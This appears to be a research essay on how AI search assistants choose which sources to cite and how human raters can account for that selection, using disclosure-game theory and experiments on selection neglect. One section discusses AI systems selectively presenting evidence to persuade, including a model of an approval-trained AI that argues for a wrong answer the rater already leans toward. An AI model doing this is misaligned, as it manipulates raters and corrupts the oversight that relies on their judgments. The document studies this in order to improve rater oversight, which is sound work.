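Part of the drift comes from the search engine, so it would occur even if the language model never changed. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper about training research agents, describes sending 100 identical queries to Google about a week apart and getting clearly different results.

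Model updates can change the search more abruptly. On the same 80 questions, GPT-5.3 Instant sent 1.06 queries per run and GPT-5.5 Instant sent 1.45. On smaller sets of about 30 questions, GPT-5.2 Instant sent 2.36 and GPT-5.4 Thinking sent 11.82. The question sets and dates differ, so the model is not the only possible cause, but a reasoning mode that searches in several rounds would probably send more queries. The search language also changed. For Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 96.8% of runs, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English in more than two thirds of runs. A rater who had learned that ChatGPT consults Chinese sources on Chinese questions could have been wrong about the next version.

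Raters may not know which model version they are judging. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking before Jiang and colleagues finished collecting their runs, and two of their sessions switched to a fallback model without notice.

### What stays the same

The websites, people and organizations behind an answer are more stable than the exact pages. The table compares repeated runs of the same question, with averages for ChatGPT and medians for the other systems.

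| System | Overlap of pages or posts | Overlap of broader units |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.30 | Websites 0.41, named entities 0.42 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.29 | Websites 0.40, named entities 0.40 |
| Reddit Answers, large communities | 0.60 | Communities 0.75 |
| Reddit Answers, small communities | 0.43 | Communities 0.62 |
| Google Deep Research | 0.01 | Named entities 0.12 |

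Broader units overlap more, partly because there are fewer of them. Goyal and colleagues checked for this by comparing runs of different questions from the same large community. The communities in those answers overlapped by only 0.08, so counting in larger units does not fully explain the 0.75 overlap for repeated questions. In the Deep Research reports, stability also depended on the number of candidates. Pykälä and Kaski found the most agreement on countries and known hacker groups, and almost none on security products. Asta's references changed between rounds, but the journals they came from barely changed. *Scientometrics* supplied 41 references in the first round and 44 in the second.

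The same difference appears when someone tries to reconstruct ChatGPT's evidence from outside. For each of the 80 queries, Jiang and colleagues also collected five pages of Google results and 20 runs through OpenAI's API, all within three days of the ChatGPT runs. Together, these found only 28.3% of the pages cited by GPT-5.3 and 26.2% of those cited by GPT-5.5, but about half of the websites. A rater who repeats the search can learn something about the publishers ChatGPT relies on, but will miss most of the pages it used.

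Topic coverage changes even less. Over the two months in which most AI Overview links changed, Kirsten and colleagues found that the share of relevant concepts each engine covered stayed about the same. But answers that cover the same topic can still contradict each other. In a separate test with questions that call for yes, no or a mixed answer, between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed within five minutes, even with the models' randomness setting at zero where the engine allowed it. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview answered no and then, five minutes later, yes.

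A rater is therefore unlikely to learn the probability that an AI will show a particular page. There are too many pages, most of them rarely appear, and the probabilities change within weeks. Even finding the item that an engine most often puts first can take many runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs are almost always enough to identify a clear favorite, but when two items are close, 25 runs are enough to identify the right one only 60% of the time.

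Raters can more easily learn an AI's habits at the level of websites, such as ChatGPT's preference for companies' own pages over Reddit threads. These habits help them judge whether sources are independent or have something to sell. But the likelihood ratio depends more directly on how often the AI shows a supporting passage when its pool also contains opposing ones. Because this rate covers many questions, the randomness of single runs would largely cancel out, and a rater would not need to know any particular page. None of these repeated-run studies measured the rate, so it is unknown whether it drifts more slowly than the citations do or just as fast.

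## How much of the rule a Bayesian rater needs

A rater who updates by Bayes' rule doesn't need to know the AI's whole selection rule, because the rule affects the rater's belief only through one number, the likelihood ratio of what the AI showed. For example, there are 2,600 ways to choose three pages out of 26. No rater will ever learn how likely ChatGPT is to choose each one, but a Bayesian rater needs only the likelihood ratio for the three pages it showed.

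Much of the rule cancels out of that ratio. Suppose an AI draws one passage at random but shows it on only half of all questions. In the running example, this halves the chance of seeing a supporting passage, from 0.6 to 0.3 if the claim is true and from 0.3 to 0.15 if it is false, so the ratio is still 2. A preference for short pages or for one newspaper also cancels, as long as those pages support true and false claims at the same rates as other pages do.

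An AI's preference for passages that agree with the claim does not cancel out of the rater's update, and its effect depends on how many passages the AI could choose from. The table shows what a rater who starts at 50% could believe after seeing one supporting passage, given progressively more knowledge of the rule.

| What the rater knows | Possible belief |
|---|---|
| The AI chose from ten passages | 1% to 99.9% |
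| Also, finding more support never makes the AI less likely to show some | 51% to 99.9% |
| The AI shows support whenever it finds any, among one to ten passages | 51% to 67% |
| The AI shows support whenever it finds any, among exactly ten | 51% |

The 1% comes from a perverse AI that shows a supporting passage only when the other nine fail to support the claim. Few people would build one, but a rater can't rule it out from the passage alone. Knowing what the AI favors and how consistently it does so narrows the range most. The exact number of passages matters less, although it can still make the difference between a belief of 67% and one of 51%.

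### The N and K model

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a sender who always favors one side. A salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but cannot lie. If the buyer can take in only K of them, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the salesman always reports the K most favorable and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

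*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) adapts this model for a laboratory experiment. The sender knows the truth, sees N independent signals about it and can show up to K of them. The sender earns more when the receiver's guess is higher, whatever the truth, while the receiver earns more when the guess is accurate. Both know N and K. Showing the K most favorable signals is again an equilibrium for every N and K. There are other equilibria, including some where the sender's choice of signals depends on the truth, but this is the only one in which the receiver always guesses higher when shown more favorable evidence.

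In the running example, the "best" passages are simply the supporting ones. Suppose the AI can show three. If all three support the claim, the rater learns that at least three of the N passages do:

likelihood ratio = P(at least 3 of N support | claim true) / P(at least 3 of N support | claim false)

The likelihood ratio is 0.216 / 0.027 = 8 when N = 3 and 0.988 / 0.617 = 1.6 when N = 10. If the AI presents only two supporting passages, the rater learns that exactly two of the N passages support the claim, and the ratio is 2² × (4/7)^(N−2).

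| Passages available (N) | Ratio after three supporting passages | Belief after three | Belief after only two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 70% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 62% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.000004 | 50% | Almost 0% |

As N grows, three supporting passages eventually provide almost no evidence for a claim, because false claims produce them too. Farina and colleagues call this the imitation effect. But a failure to find three becomes stronger evidence against the claim, which they call the revelation effect. Because these effects oppose each other, a larger N can leave the rater better or worse informed overall.

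N is the number of independent signals, which can be smaller than the number of pages. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages and cited 3. If it had picked the three most favorable of 26 independent passages, the rater should move from 50% to 50.2%. If the 26 pages only repeated five independent sources, and the three it cited came from different ones, the rater should move to 81%. A page count from the AI's search log would be accurate in both cases, but in the second it would lead the rater to update too little.

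### When the rater does not know N

As the first table shows, a rater who knows that the AI always shows support if it can, but knows only that N is between 1 and 10, can still place the belief between 51% and 67%. If the rater considers all ten values equally likely, the belief should be 55%.

These bounds assume that N does not depend on whether the claim is true. It might, since true claims may attract more pages, or false ones may attract more argument. If N could be anything from 1 to 10 for a true claim and a different value for a false one, the bounds would widen to 38% and 77%.

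Uncertainty about N also makes it easier for a sender to hide evidence. When the receiver knows how much evidence the sender has, hiding it tends to fail. A seller with the best possible test result will show it, so buyers assume that a silent seller has something worse. The seller with the second-best result then gains by showing it too, and so on down to the worst. In a version of Milgrom's model where the buyer can detect any withholding and can read any amount, the seller discloses everything in every sequential equilibrium, a type of equilibrium that requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every report.

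Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. One of Dye's explanations is that the sender may have no evidence, so silence may be innocent. Suppose a seller has a test score with probability one half, and any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In equilibrium, the seller hides every score below 41, and buyers who hear nothing estimate the quality at 41. If buyers are 90% sure that a score exists, the seller can hide only scores below 24, and at 99% only those below 9. Shin (1994, 2003) extended the idea to a sender with an uncertain amount of good and bad news, who withholds all the bad news.

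*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies senders with large data sets who may delete any records. In one example, a developer submits test results for an algorithm that predicts rain. A good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of tests and raises a false alarm in 10%. For a weak one, the figures are 40% and 30%. A developer who has tested a weak algorithm 900 times can delete 300 records, mostly false alarms, and the remaining 600 will exactly match the results of a good algorithm.

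If the receiver knows that there were 900 tests, they can tell that 300 are missing, so hiding them doesn't work. Otherwise, the receiver has to judge by the amount of data. Gao considers a case where good and weak algorithms are equally common and developers most often have about half of the maximum possible data. A submission of more than two thirds of the maximum proves that the algorithm is good, because no weak one could supply that many matching records. At half the maximum, the probability that it is good is 57%, and below a third it is 31%. An honest developer with a good algorithm but little data can therefore leave the receiver less confident in the algorithm than the 50% they started with. Developers with a weak algorithm and a lot of data gain at the expense of these honest developers.

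Gao also shows that nobody can detect the deletions from the submitted data without some idea of how much data there should have been. Similarly, a rater who is shown three convincing passages by an AI can't tell from those passages alone whether there were only three or the AI left out 23 others. Gao's equilibrium comes closer to full disclosure as the receiver becomes less uncertain about the amount of data.

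Knowing how many experiments a sender can run is useful to the receiver even when the sender decides how many to run. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most five more, the sender can disclose all five results, even uninformative ones, to prove that nothing is hidden. If the receiver is unsure of the limit, the same five results don't prove this. An AI could in principle account for every search in the same way if its search budget were fixed and public, but not if it decided for itself when to stop.

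### What the rater loses even when N is known

Knowing N leads to full disclosure in Gao's model but not in the N and K model, because the senders face different limits. Gao's sender can submit every record, so submitting only 600 records from 900 tests is suspicious. In the N and K model, an AI with room for three passages has to leave out seven of ten, whatever they contain. It shows the same three supporting passages whether or not the other seven agree with them, so a rater can't infer from the omission whether they do.

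A rater who knows N and the rule is still well calibrated, so 62% of the claims they give a 62% chance are true. But they know less than a rater who has read all ten passages. The difference is easiest to see if the rater has to call each claim true or false. The table shows how often those calls would be right when the AI always shows the most favorable passages and the rater knows this.

| Passages available (N) | AI shows the best one | AI shows the best three | Rater reads all |
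|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| 6 | 56% | 78% | 78% |
| 10 | 51% | 69% | 84% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 99% |

Fifty passages contain enough evidence to settle nearly every claim, but a rater who sees only the best three would do about as well by guessing. Telling the rater that there are fifty passages would prevent overconfidence but would not recover any of the lost information.

A statistical correction has the same drawback. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) considered researchers who test a new algorithm on many data sets and report only the best results. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who can choose one data set out of ten has a 40% chance of making a worthless algorithm look like an improvement, and with fifty the chance is 92%. Readers can correct for this if they know the number of data sets, but Komiyama and Maehara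 consider that number generally hard to infer. The corrected test is also so strict that it misses many real improvements.

### When selection helps

In the same table, a rater who sees the best three of six passages is right 78% of the time, while one who sees three passages drawn at random is right only 72% of the time. A rater who could read all six would call the claim true if at least three supported it. The best three all support the claim exactly when at least three of the six do, so they are as useful for this decision as all six. The best one of two also beats a single random passage, though only by 66.5% to 65%.

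Farina and colleagues predict the same rise and fall in their own version, which has four grades of signal instead of two. When the sender shows three signals, the predicted correlation between the truth and the receiver's guess is 0.70 for N = 3, 0.85 for N = 10 and 0.24 for N = 50. With only a few grades, the correlation must eventually fall to zero, because every sender can find K top-grade signals once N is large enough.

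Limiting a sender's discretion makes disclosures more informative only under certain circumstances, as Fishman and Hagerty (1990) showed in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out general conditions for evidence that varies continuously in strength.

Whether a receiver learns more from the highest of several observations than from a random one depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose each observation equals the truth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normal, the highest of ten observations has a standard deviation of only about 0.59. It is too high on average, but a receiver who knows N, the number of observations, can subtract the average excess and get a more precise measurement than a random observation would give. If the noise is exponential,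 extreme values are more common, so the highest of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24 and the receiver learns less from it. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, with normal noise, the highest observation from an unlimited pool would reveal the truth.

How much a selected passage tells raters could depend on how finely they can grade evidence. If they register only whether a passage supports the claim, an AI searching a large pool can probably find a top-grade passage even for a false claim, so finding one tells them little. If they can tell a large controlled trial from an anecdote, and trials that favor false claims are rare, then the strength of the best passage the AI can find is evidence about the claim. A weak passage from an AI that searched hard for support counts against the claim. In both cases the rater needs to know that the AI was looking for the strongest support, and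 roughly how widely it searched.

### Three policies

Farina and colleagues discuss three ways to limit the damage from selection. One is to reduce N, for example by requiring job applicants to report particular parts of their experience. Reducing N can raise or lower accuracy. In the running example with three passages shown, cutting the pool from ten to six raises the share of correct calls from 69% to 78%, but cutting it further to three lowers the share to 72%. A search assistant that reads fewer pages may also give worse answers, a problem the model leaves out because its sender already knows the truth.

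Raising K helps a Bayesian rater with enough time, who can ignore any extra passages. With ten passages available, the share of correct calls rises from 51% for one passage to 69% for three and 84% for five, which is as good as reading all ten. The gain comes from the extra room. In theory, requiring the AI to fill the places it already has would change nothing, because the rater already treats an empty place as a missing piece of support.

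This advantage disappears if the rater ignores selection. With N = 10, such a rater is 16 points too confident after one supporting passage and 27 points too confident after three (89% instead of 62%). Komiyama and Maehara found the same problem with data sets, where a researcher can report up to nearly half of the available results and still make a worthless algorithm look good. This caveat applies to real people, since Farina and colleagues' receivers corrected for selection too little in the laboratory.

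The remaining option is to compress the evidence, as nutrition labels and bond ratings do. In the running example, a count loses nothing, because all passages have the same strength. "Six of ten support the claim" gives a ratio of 6.8 and a belief of 87%. Real passages differ in ways that a count hides. If five of the six supporting pages copied one press release, there would be only two independent sources in favor and four against, and the right belief would be 30%. Someone also has to check the count, because an AI that selects passages to persuade the rater could classify them with the same aim.

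A fourth option, showing one passage from each side, tells a rater little. Out of ten passages, an AI can nearly always find one that supports the claim and one that does not, so the pair should move a rater from 50% to only 51%. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead a reader who simply averages. If a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, the true average is 5, but a display with equal numbers of each averages 6.5. Cao and Sun show that two opposed advocates can lead such a reader to the right answer if each observation has its own share of the space and nobody can reassign the share of a withheld one, so the rare 9s take up little room.

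### Whether an AI behaves like the sender in the model

These results for N and K assume a sender who favors the same conclusion whatever the truth. Language models can play that part. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models with theoretical predictions for persuasion games, and two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the predictions closely enough to pass. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that stronger models gained substantially more from choosing what to reveal. Both results are over a year old, and current models are probably better at this. But the experiments assigned the models the role of persuader, so they are evidence of ability, not of what a search assistant does by default.

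ChatGPT's preference for pages near the top of its search results doesn't fit the assumption well. When a model does look for support, as with post-rationalized citations, it looks for support for an answer it has already reached, and that answer varies with the question.

This difference can reverse the effect of N. An AI might read ten passages, honestly decide which answer they favor, and then show three passages on that side. In the running example, it should call a claim true if at least five passages support it, which happens for 83% of true claims and 15% of false ones. Three supporting passages from this AI justify 85% confidence in the claim, compared with 62% for the sender with a fixed goal. The passages add no information beyond the AI's answer, because it can always find three for whichever answer it gives. If there are fifty passages to choose from instead of ten, the justified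 confidence rises to 99% for the honest AI and falls to 50% for the sender with a fixed goal.

A rater who learns only that the AI read fifty pages cannot tell whether to become more or less confident. If the AI had read ten pages and the rater considered both kinds of AI equally likely, three supporting passages would justify 70% confidence.

An AI trained on raters' approval may have yet another goal, which is to get its answer accepted. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models an AI that knows the right answer, can find evidence for any answer, and gains mainly when the human picks the answer it gave. The human ignores the fact that the AI selected the evidence, and in the simplest case each piece multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7. Suppose the human gives the right answer a 20% chance and a wrong one 80%. One piece of evidence for the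 right answer raises its odds from 0.25 to 0.68. The human still favors the wrong answer, so the AI does better by arguing for that one.

An AI like this favors whichever side the rater already leans toward, so its evidence is least informative when it confirms the rater's opinion. To interpret that evidence, the rater would need to know how well the AI can infer their opinion from the question or the conversation, which neither N nor K describes.

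## What people do when they are told the selection rule

The calculations so far assume a rater who applies Bayes' rule without error. Real people may ignore a selection rule they know, or correct for it too little. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments where people see only part of the evidence and are told varying amounts about how a computer or another person chose it. Most of these tasks are much simpler than judging an AI's answer. People who struggle to interpret a selection of colored balls will probably not do better with a selection of web pages, so a failure in the laboratory is more informative than a success.

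### Red and blue balls

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave 186 undergraduates in Valencia a guessing task. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls and knew that 10, 40 or 60 of them were red, with equal probability. A computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed the student every red ball drawn but only 10% of the blue ones. The student then guessed how many balls in the urn were red and stated how likely the guess was to be right. Each student did this ten times with the same urn, and one randomly chosen guess earned €10 if it was correct.

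The students differed only in what they knew about the process. One group of 62 learned the exact rule. Another 62 learned that they would see only some of the five draws, but not which ones. The last 62 learned only that between zero and five balls would appear each time.

Suppose the first round shows two red balls and no blue ones. A student who knows the rule can work out that the other three draws were blue, because the computer never hides a red ball, while a student who takes the screen at face value considers only the two red balls.

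| Red balls in the urn | Chance of two reds and three blues, in a given order | Belief with the rule | Chance of two reds in two draws | Belief at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.007 | 11% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.035 | 53% | 0.4² = 0.16 | 30% |
| 60 | 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.023 | 36% | 0.6² = 0.36 | 68% |

The correct best guess is 40, but the face-value guess is 60. The 10% figure doesn't affect the correct answer, because the chance that three blue balls all stay hidden is 0.9³ whichever urn they came from. The student needs to know only that there were five draws and that every hidden ball is blue. The warned group knew the number of draws but not that every hidden ball was blue.

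| What the students knew | Guesses of 60 | Average guess in the last round | Students who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 36.6 | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 51.0 | 46.8% |
| Neither | 56.6% | 49.8 | 38.7% |

A third of the urns had 60 red balls, so about a third of guesses should have been 60, and the average guess should have been about 36.7. Students who knew the rule came close to both figures. Those who only knew that some draws were hidden guessed 60 almost as often as those who knew nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant.

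All three groups were about equally confident in their guesses, and their confidence tended to rise over the ten rounds. A developer who compared the three disclosures by asking people how sure they felt would not be able to tell which one worked.

Students who did not know the rule had no single correct answer, and they could reasonably start by assuming that the computer hid balls at random. Many of them soon had reason to doubt this. With 40 red balls in the urn, about 87% of the balls on the screen would be red, although the students knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Their guesses still moved further from the truth as this evidence built up. In the warned group, students who did better on a test of reflective thinking followed the face-value rule more closely, and training in statistics made no systematic difference. Hiring more careful raters may therefore not make up for a missing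 disclosure.

The evidence of hidden balls was also less clear for some students. López-Pérez and colleagues show that a careful reasoner who is unsure whether anything is hidden can become more convinced that nothing is. For example, the screen is certain to be empty if the computer drew no balls that round, but unlikely to be empty if it drew five, since all five would have to be hidden. Students with few red balls in their urns saw many nearly empty screens. As in Gao's model of deleted records, people may not be able to detect the selection from the visible evidence alone.

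Telling students the rule removed the bias, but only 57% of their guesses were the best ones given the draws so far. Many of the errors came from students who considered only the latest five draws, or whose evidence was close to the border between two answers. For training an AI, such scattered errors do less damage than a shared bias, because a reward model learns from many raters and their random errors partly cancel out.

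The task is still far from judging an AI's answers. The rule fit in one sentence and never changed, and balls of the same color were equivalent as evidence.

### Knowing the rule and still ignoring it

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reported large errors among people who also knew the exact rule. At the University of Bonn, participants had to estimate the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants could not start until they had correctly answered questions about this rule.

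An AI that looks for evidence supporting what the user already believes would select in much the same way. In this respect, the experiment is closer to the problem of AI answers than the urn experiment is, even though its evidence is numbers instead of text.

In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. Participants who saw 150 first and guessed high then saw the other three high numbers. They could work out that two numbers were missing and that both were below 100, so each would be 70 on average. The best estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110, while the average of the four visible numbers is 130. The participants' mean estimate was 119.

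A control group saw the same numbers plus a stand-in for each hidden one, which was 70 if the hidden number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. The stand-ins added no information, because the selection rule already implied them. The control group's mean estimate was 110.

To compare tasks, Enke calculated a neglect score for each estimate. A score of 0 means the estimate is correct given the rule, and a score of 1 means it equals the average of the visible numbers.

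| Condition | Average neglect |
|---|---|
| Stand-ins for the hidden numbers on screen | About 0 |
| Rule known, no stand-ins | 0.49 |
| The same condition in a later session | 0.50 |
| The same, with a reminder about the hidden numbers | 0.30 |

Few participants consistently made half of the necessary correction, although the average was 0.5. About half of the participants used a stable method, and 87% of these either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. A disclosure might likewise work well for some raters and not at all for others.

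Some participants first completed six similar tasks, then learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned. They still showed as much neglect as participants without this feedback. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had the same evidence, but most hardly changed them. Telling raters which of their past verdicts were wrong, or letting them see each other's verdicts, may therefore be a poor substitute for showing them what they missed.

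Most participants had the skills to make the correction. Nearly 80% gave the right answer when Enke asked for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below. Participants seem to have erred because they never thought about the hidden numbers. In another condition that supports this explanation, the computer drew eight numbers and hid four of them at random, so the visible ones were not biased. The best estimate would still count each hidden number as 100, the average of all possible draws. Many participants again averaged only the numbers they could see, and their neglect scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main experiment.

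The reminder, a one-sentence hint to pay attention to the balls not shown, appeared at the end of the instructions and again on the screen where participants gave their estimates. It cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10, so the typical estimate came close to the correct one, but a minority remained far off.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Participants in both experiments knew the exact rule and had passed a test of their understanding. Yet the informed students in Valencia had almost no bias, while the participants in Bonn went about halfway towards ignoring the hidden numbers. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that the Valencia students did better because their task was easier. They also mention an investment experiment by Barron and colleagues, in which people neglected selection under a known rule and the calculation was harder than in Valencia.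 But the Valencia experiment did not test this explanation, because its three groups differed only in what they knew.

Enke tested the effect of making the visible numbers more complicated without making the hidden ones harder to work out. In two conditions, every number below 100 was a 70, so participants who had guessed high knew exactly what was missing. In the simple condition, every number above 100 was a 130, and a screen might show 130 four times. In the complex condition, a comparable screen might show 150, 104, 148 and 114. Average neglect was 0.13 in the simple condition and roughly 0.4 in the complex one. When Enke kept the complicated numbers but drew only two instead of six, neglect fell to 0.22.

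The simple condition is also the closest to the Valencia task, with two possible values and about as many draws, and it produced similar results. Neglect averaged 0.13 in Bonn, and in Valencia 16.3% of the informed students' guesses fitted the face-value rule better than the correct one. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but most of the disagreement between the two sets of results seems to disappear when the tasks are equally simple.

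Complexity is probably not the only reason. The students in Valencia chose among three answers, so a small bias would often have left their guess unchanged, whereas participants in Bonn could enter any number from 50 to 150. The students also stayed with one urn for ten rounds, while those in Bonn faced new numbers in every task.

The two experiments' results on warnings also seem to conflict. Telling students in Valencia that some draws were hidden did not help, but a similar hint in Bonn removed a large part of the neglect. This may be because participants in Bonn already knew the rule, so they could work out the hidden numbers once the hint made them think of them. The warned students in Valencia could not work out the color of the hidden balls even if they thought about them. If this explanation is right, a rater needs both the rule and a reminder to use it, and a general notice that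 an AI may have left something out will do little by itself.

### When a person chooses the evidence

The computers in Valencia and Bonn followed fixed rules, whereas Farina and colleagues tested their N and K model with human senders who had a stake in the outcome. The 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University, half of whom acted as receivers. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability, and each ball in it carried a letter from A to D. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver up to K of N balls drawn from the urn. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender gained from a high answer.

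Receivers knew N and K, but nobody told them how senders chose. This is like telling a rater that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages and cited 3. Receivers also had an advantage that raters rarely have, because after each of the 30 rounds they saw the urn's color and all N balls, including those the sender had held back.

People became more skeptical as N, the number of balls the sender had, grew. When the sender could show only one ball and showed an A, people's average guess was 82% if the sender had only that ball and 64% if the sender had chosen it from 50. Bayes' rule gives 82% for a sender who always shows an A. The 64% is too high for a sender who always shows the best ball, because almost any 50 balls include an A, so the right guess is barely above 50%.

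Some senders were more honest than that and avoided showing good letters from a yellow urn, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best guesses given how senders actually behaved. For messages with equally good letters in the last 15 rounds, the table compares how far a larger N lowered receivers' guesses with how far it should have.

| Balls the sender can show | Change in N | Drop in receivers' guesses | Drop in the best guesses |
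|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 1 to 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 1 | From 1 to 50 | 17 points | 26 points |
| 3 | From 3 to 10 | 25 points | 31 points |
| 3 | From 3 to 50 | 28 points | 43 points |

Receivers made about four fifths of the necessary correction in the third case and about two thirds in the others. They lost much of the available information because of this shortfall. When senders could show three balls out of 50, the best possible guesses would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the true color, but the actual guesses had a correlation of 0.15.

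Farina and colleagues can reproduce these errors with a model in which some receivers correct fully for the selection and others take the evidence at face value. Enke's experiment found the same two kinds of participants, but a model that fits averages does not prove that individual receivers behaved this way.

Another possible reason is that receivers cannot use N and K to fill in what is missing. They could in Valencia, where the hidden balls had to be blue, and in Bonn, where each hidden number could count as 70 or 130. But when the best of 50 balls is an A, a receiver who sees only that ball learns almost nothing about the other 49. The receiver has to work out how often a yellow urn would produce the same message, which is harder than adding the missing items back. Raters face the same problem when an AI has room for only a few passages.

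Experiments with fixed rules show that people fail to correct for more than human motives. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) used both human and robot persuaders, whose goal was to get a decision-maker to approve a project. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Cotton, 2017) summarized an early version of the design, in which a researcher drew one piece of evidence and either reported it or drew another to report instead. Decision-makers in the 2023 study did not allow enough for manipulation, but their responses mostly changed between conditions in the direction that theory predicts for a rational person. Manipulation can in theory leave decision-makers better off, and it sometimes did so despite their errors.

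### When people learn how accurate an AI is

The experiment with the most realistic judgments tested a different kind of disclosure. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw whether an AI system trained to estimate ages from photographs had classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer.

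One group of 189 people received no information about the AI. The other 188 were told which laboratory had programmed it, that it used only the photograph, and that it was correct about 76% of the time. They also saw with every recommendation that the AI correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

The AI labels 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21 as "over 21", so the likelihood ratio for that label is about 2.8. A Bayesian who starts at 45% should therefore move to about 69% if the AI's errors are unrelated to their own. The errors are probably somewhat related, since both judge the same photograph, so the right move is likely to be smaller than 24 points. Across both groups, participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by about 8 points on average.

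The disclosure made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the two groups revised their beliefs in similar ways. Overall, 61.8% of first answers and 66.2% of final answers were on the right side of 50%. Following the AI every time would have raised that share to 76.3%. In 78.6% of cases, participants did not change their answer.

The disclosure did change some beliefs about the AI. Informed participants gave a higher estimate of how often it was right when it said "over 21" (70.9% on average, compared with 65.1% in the other group and a true rate of 73.3%). But their estimates of its overall accuracy were still off by 14 points on average, even though the instructions had stated that accuracy. A survey of people's beliefs about an AI could therefore show a small improvement even when their judgments don't improve.

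This result is only weak evidence against disclosing a selection rule. Kovach and colleagues point out that people already had roughly accurate beliefs about the AI. The uninformed group estimated its overall accuracy at 67% and the informed group at 68%, so there was little for the disclosure to correct. Raters who treat chosen passages as a random sample start much further from the truth. The AI in this experiment also gave a verdict without any evidence, so participants had no selected passages to interpret. The result still suggests that people do not automatically turn correct probabilities into correct updates, even when the numbers are on the screen every time.

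### What a usable disclosure would contain

A notice that an AI may have omitted relevant passages is much like the warning in Valencia, which did not help. The rater learns that something is missing but not which way to correct for it. A usable disclosure must state exactly those parts of the rule that affect the likelihood ratio, and can omit the rest. For the urns, it would have been enough to say that the computer drew five balls and hid only blue ones.

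A similar sentence could greatly change what a rater should believe. In the running example, a rater who takes three supporting passages at face value moves from 50% to 89%. If the rater learns that the AI found ten passages and left out only those that did not support the claim, the other seven must be unsupportive. The likelihood ratio is then 2³ × (4/7)⁷ ≈ 0.16, and the rater should instead move to 14%. Even without this calculation, the rater can see that three supporting passages out of ten is a poor result.

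Few deployed systems follow a rule that can be stated so simply and accurately. ChatGPT's citations depend on rank, brands and chance, and the pattern changes within weeks. A more accurate description would give probabilities, such as how often the AI omits an opposing passage when it finds one. But the rater would then face a harder calculation, closer to the ones that receivers in New York and participants judging faces did not complete. A more exact description is therefore less simple, unless developers simplify the rule itself, for example by having the AI show every passage of one kind.

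The material around the disclosure should be simple too. In Bonn, the rule was no harder to apply in the complex condition, but the visible numbers took more effort to process and participants thought less about the hidden ones. A long answer with many citations could distract a rater in the same way, even if the note about omitted passages is short and clear. None of these experiments tested this with text.

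The missing items should also be in view when the rater decides. In Bonn, showing people stand-ins for the missing items brought their estimates close to the correct answer, which neither knowing the rule nor getting a reminder did. The stand-ins were only approximate, since a 70 could represent a 50, a 70 or a 90. This suggests that raters might benefit from a short label for each omitted passage, such as "supports" or "opposes", without reading every passage. Designs that show raters passages the AI did not choose use the same idea. But in Bonn a computer produced the stand-ins by a fixed rule. If the AI labels the passages it omitted, the rater also needs to know how it chose the labels.

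## Describing the search and selection procedure to raters

Describing the search and selection procedure to raters is probably the easiest of the three remedies to implement, because the search software can record most of what happened. The description can be a line under the answer ("26 pages found, 3 cited"), a log of every query and result, or the model's own explanation of why it chose its sources. These formats differ in how easy they are to check and how much they help a rater judge the claim.

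### What a disclosure can contain

The table lists the possible contents, roughly from most to least checkable.

| Content | How someone could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Read them in the log | Why the model wrote them |
| Number of passages retrieved | Count the results in the log | How many are independent, and how many support the claim |
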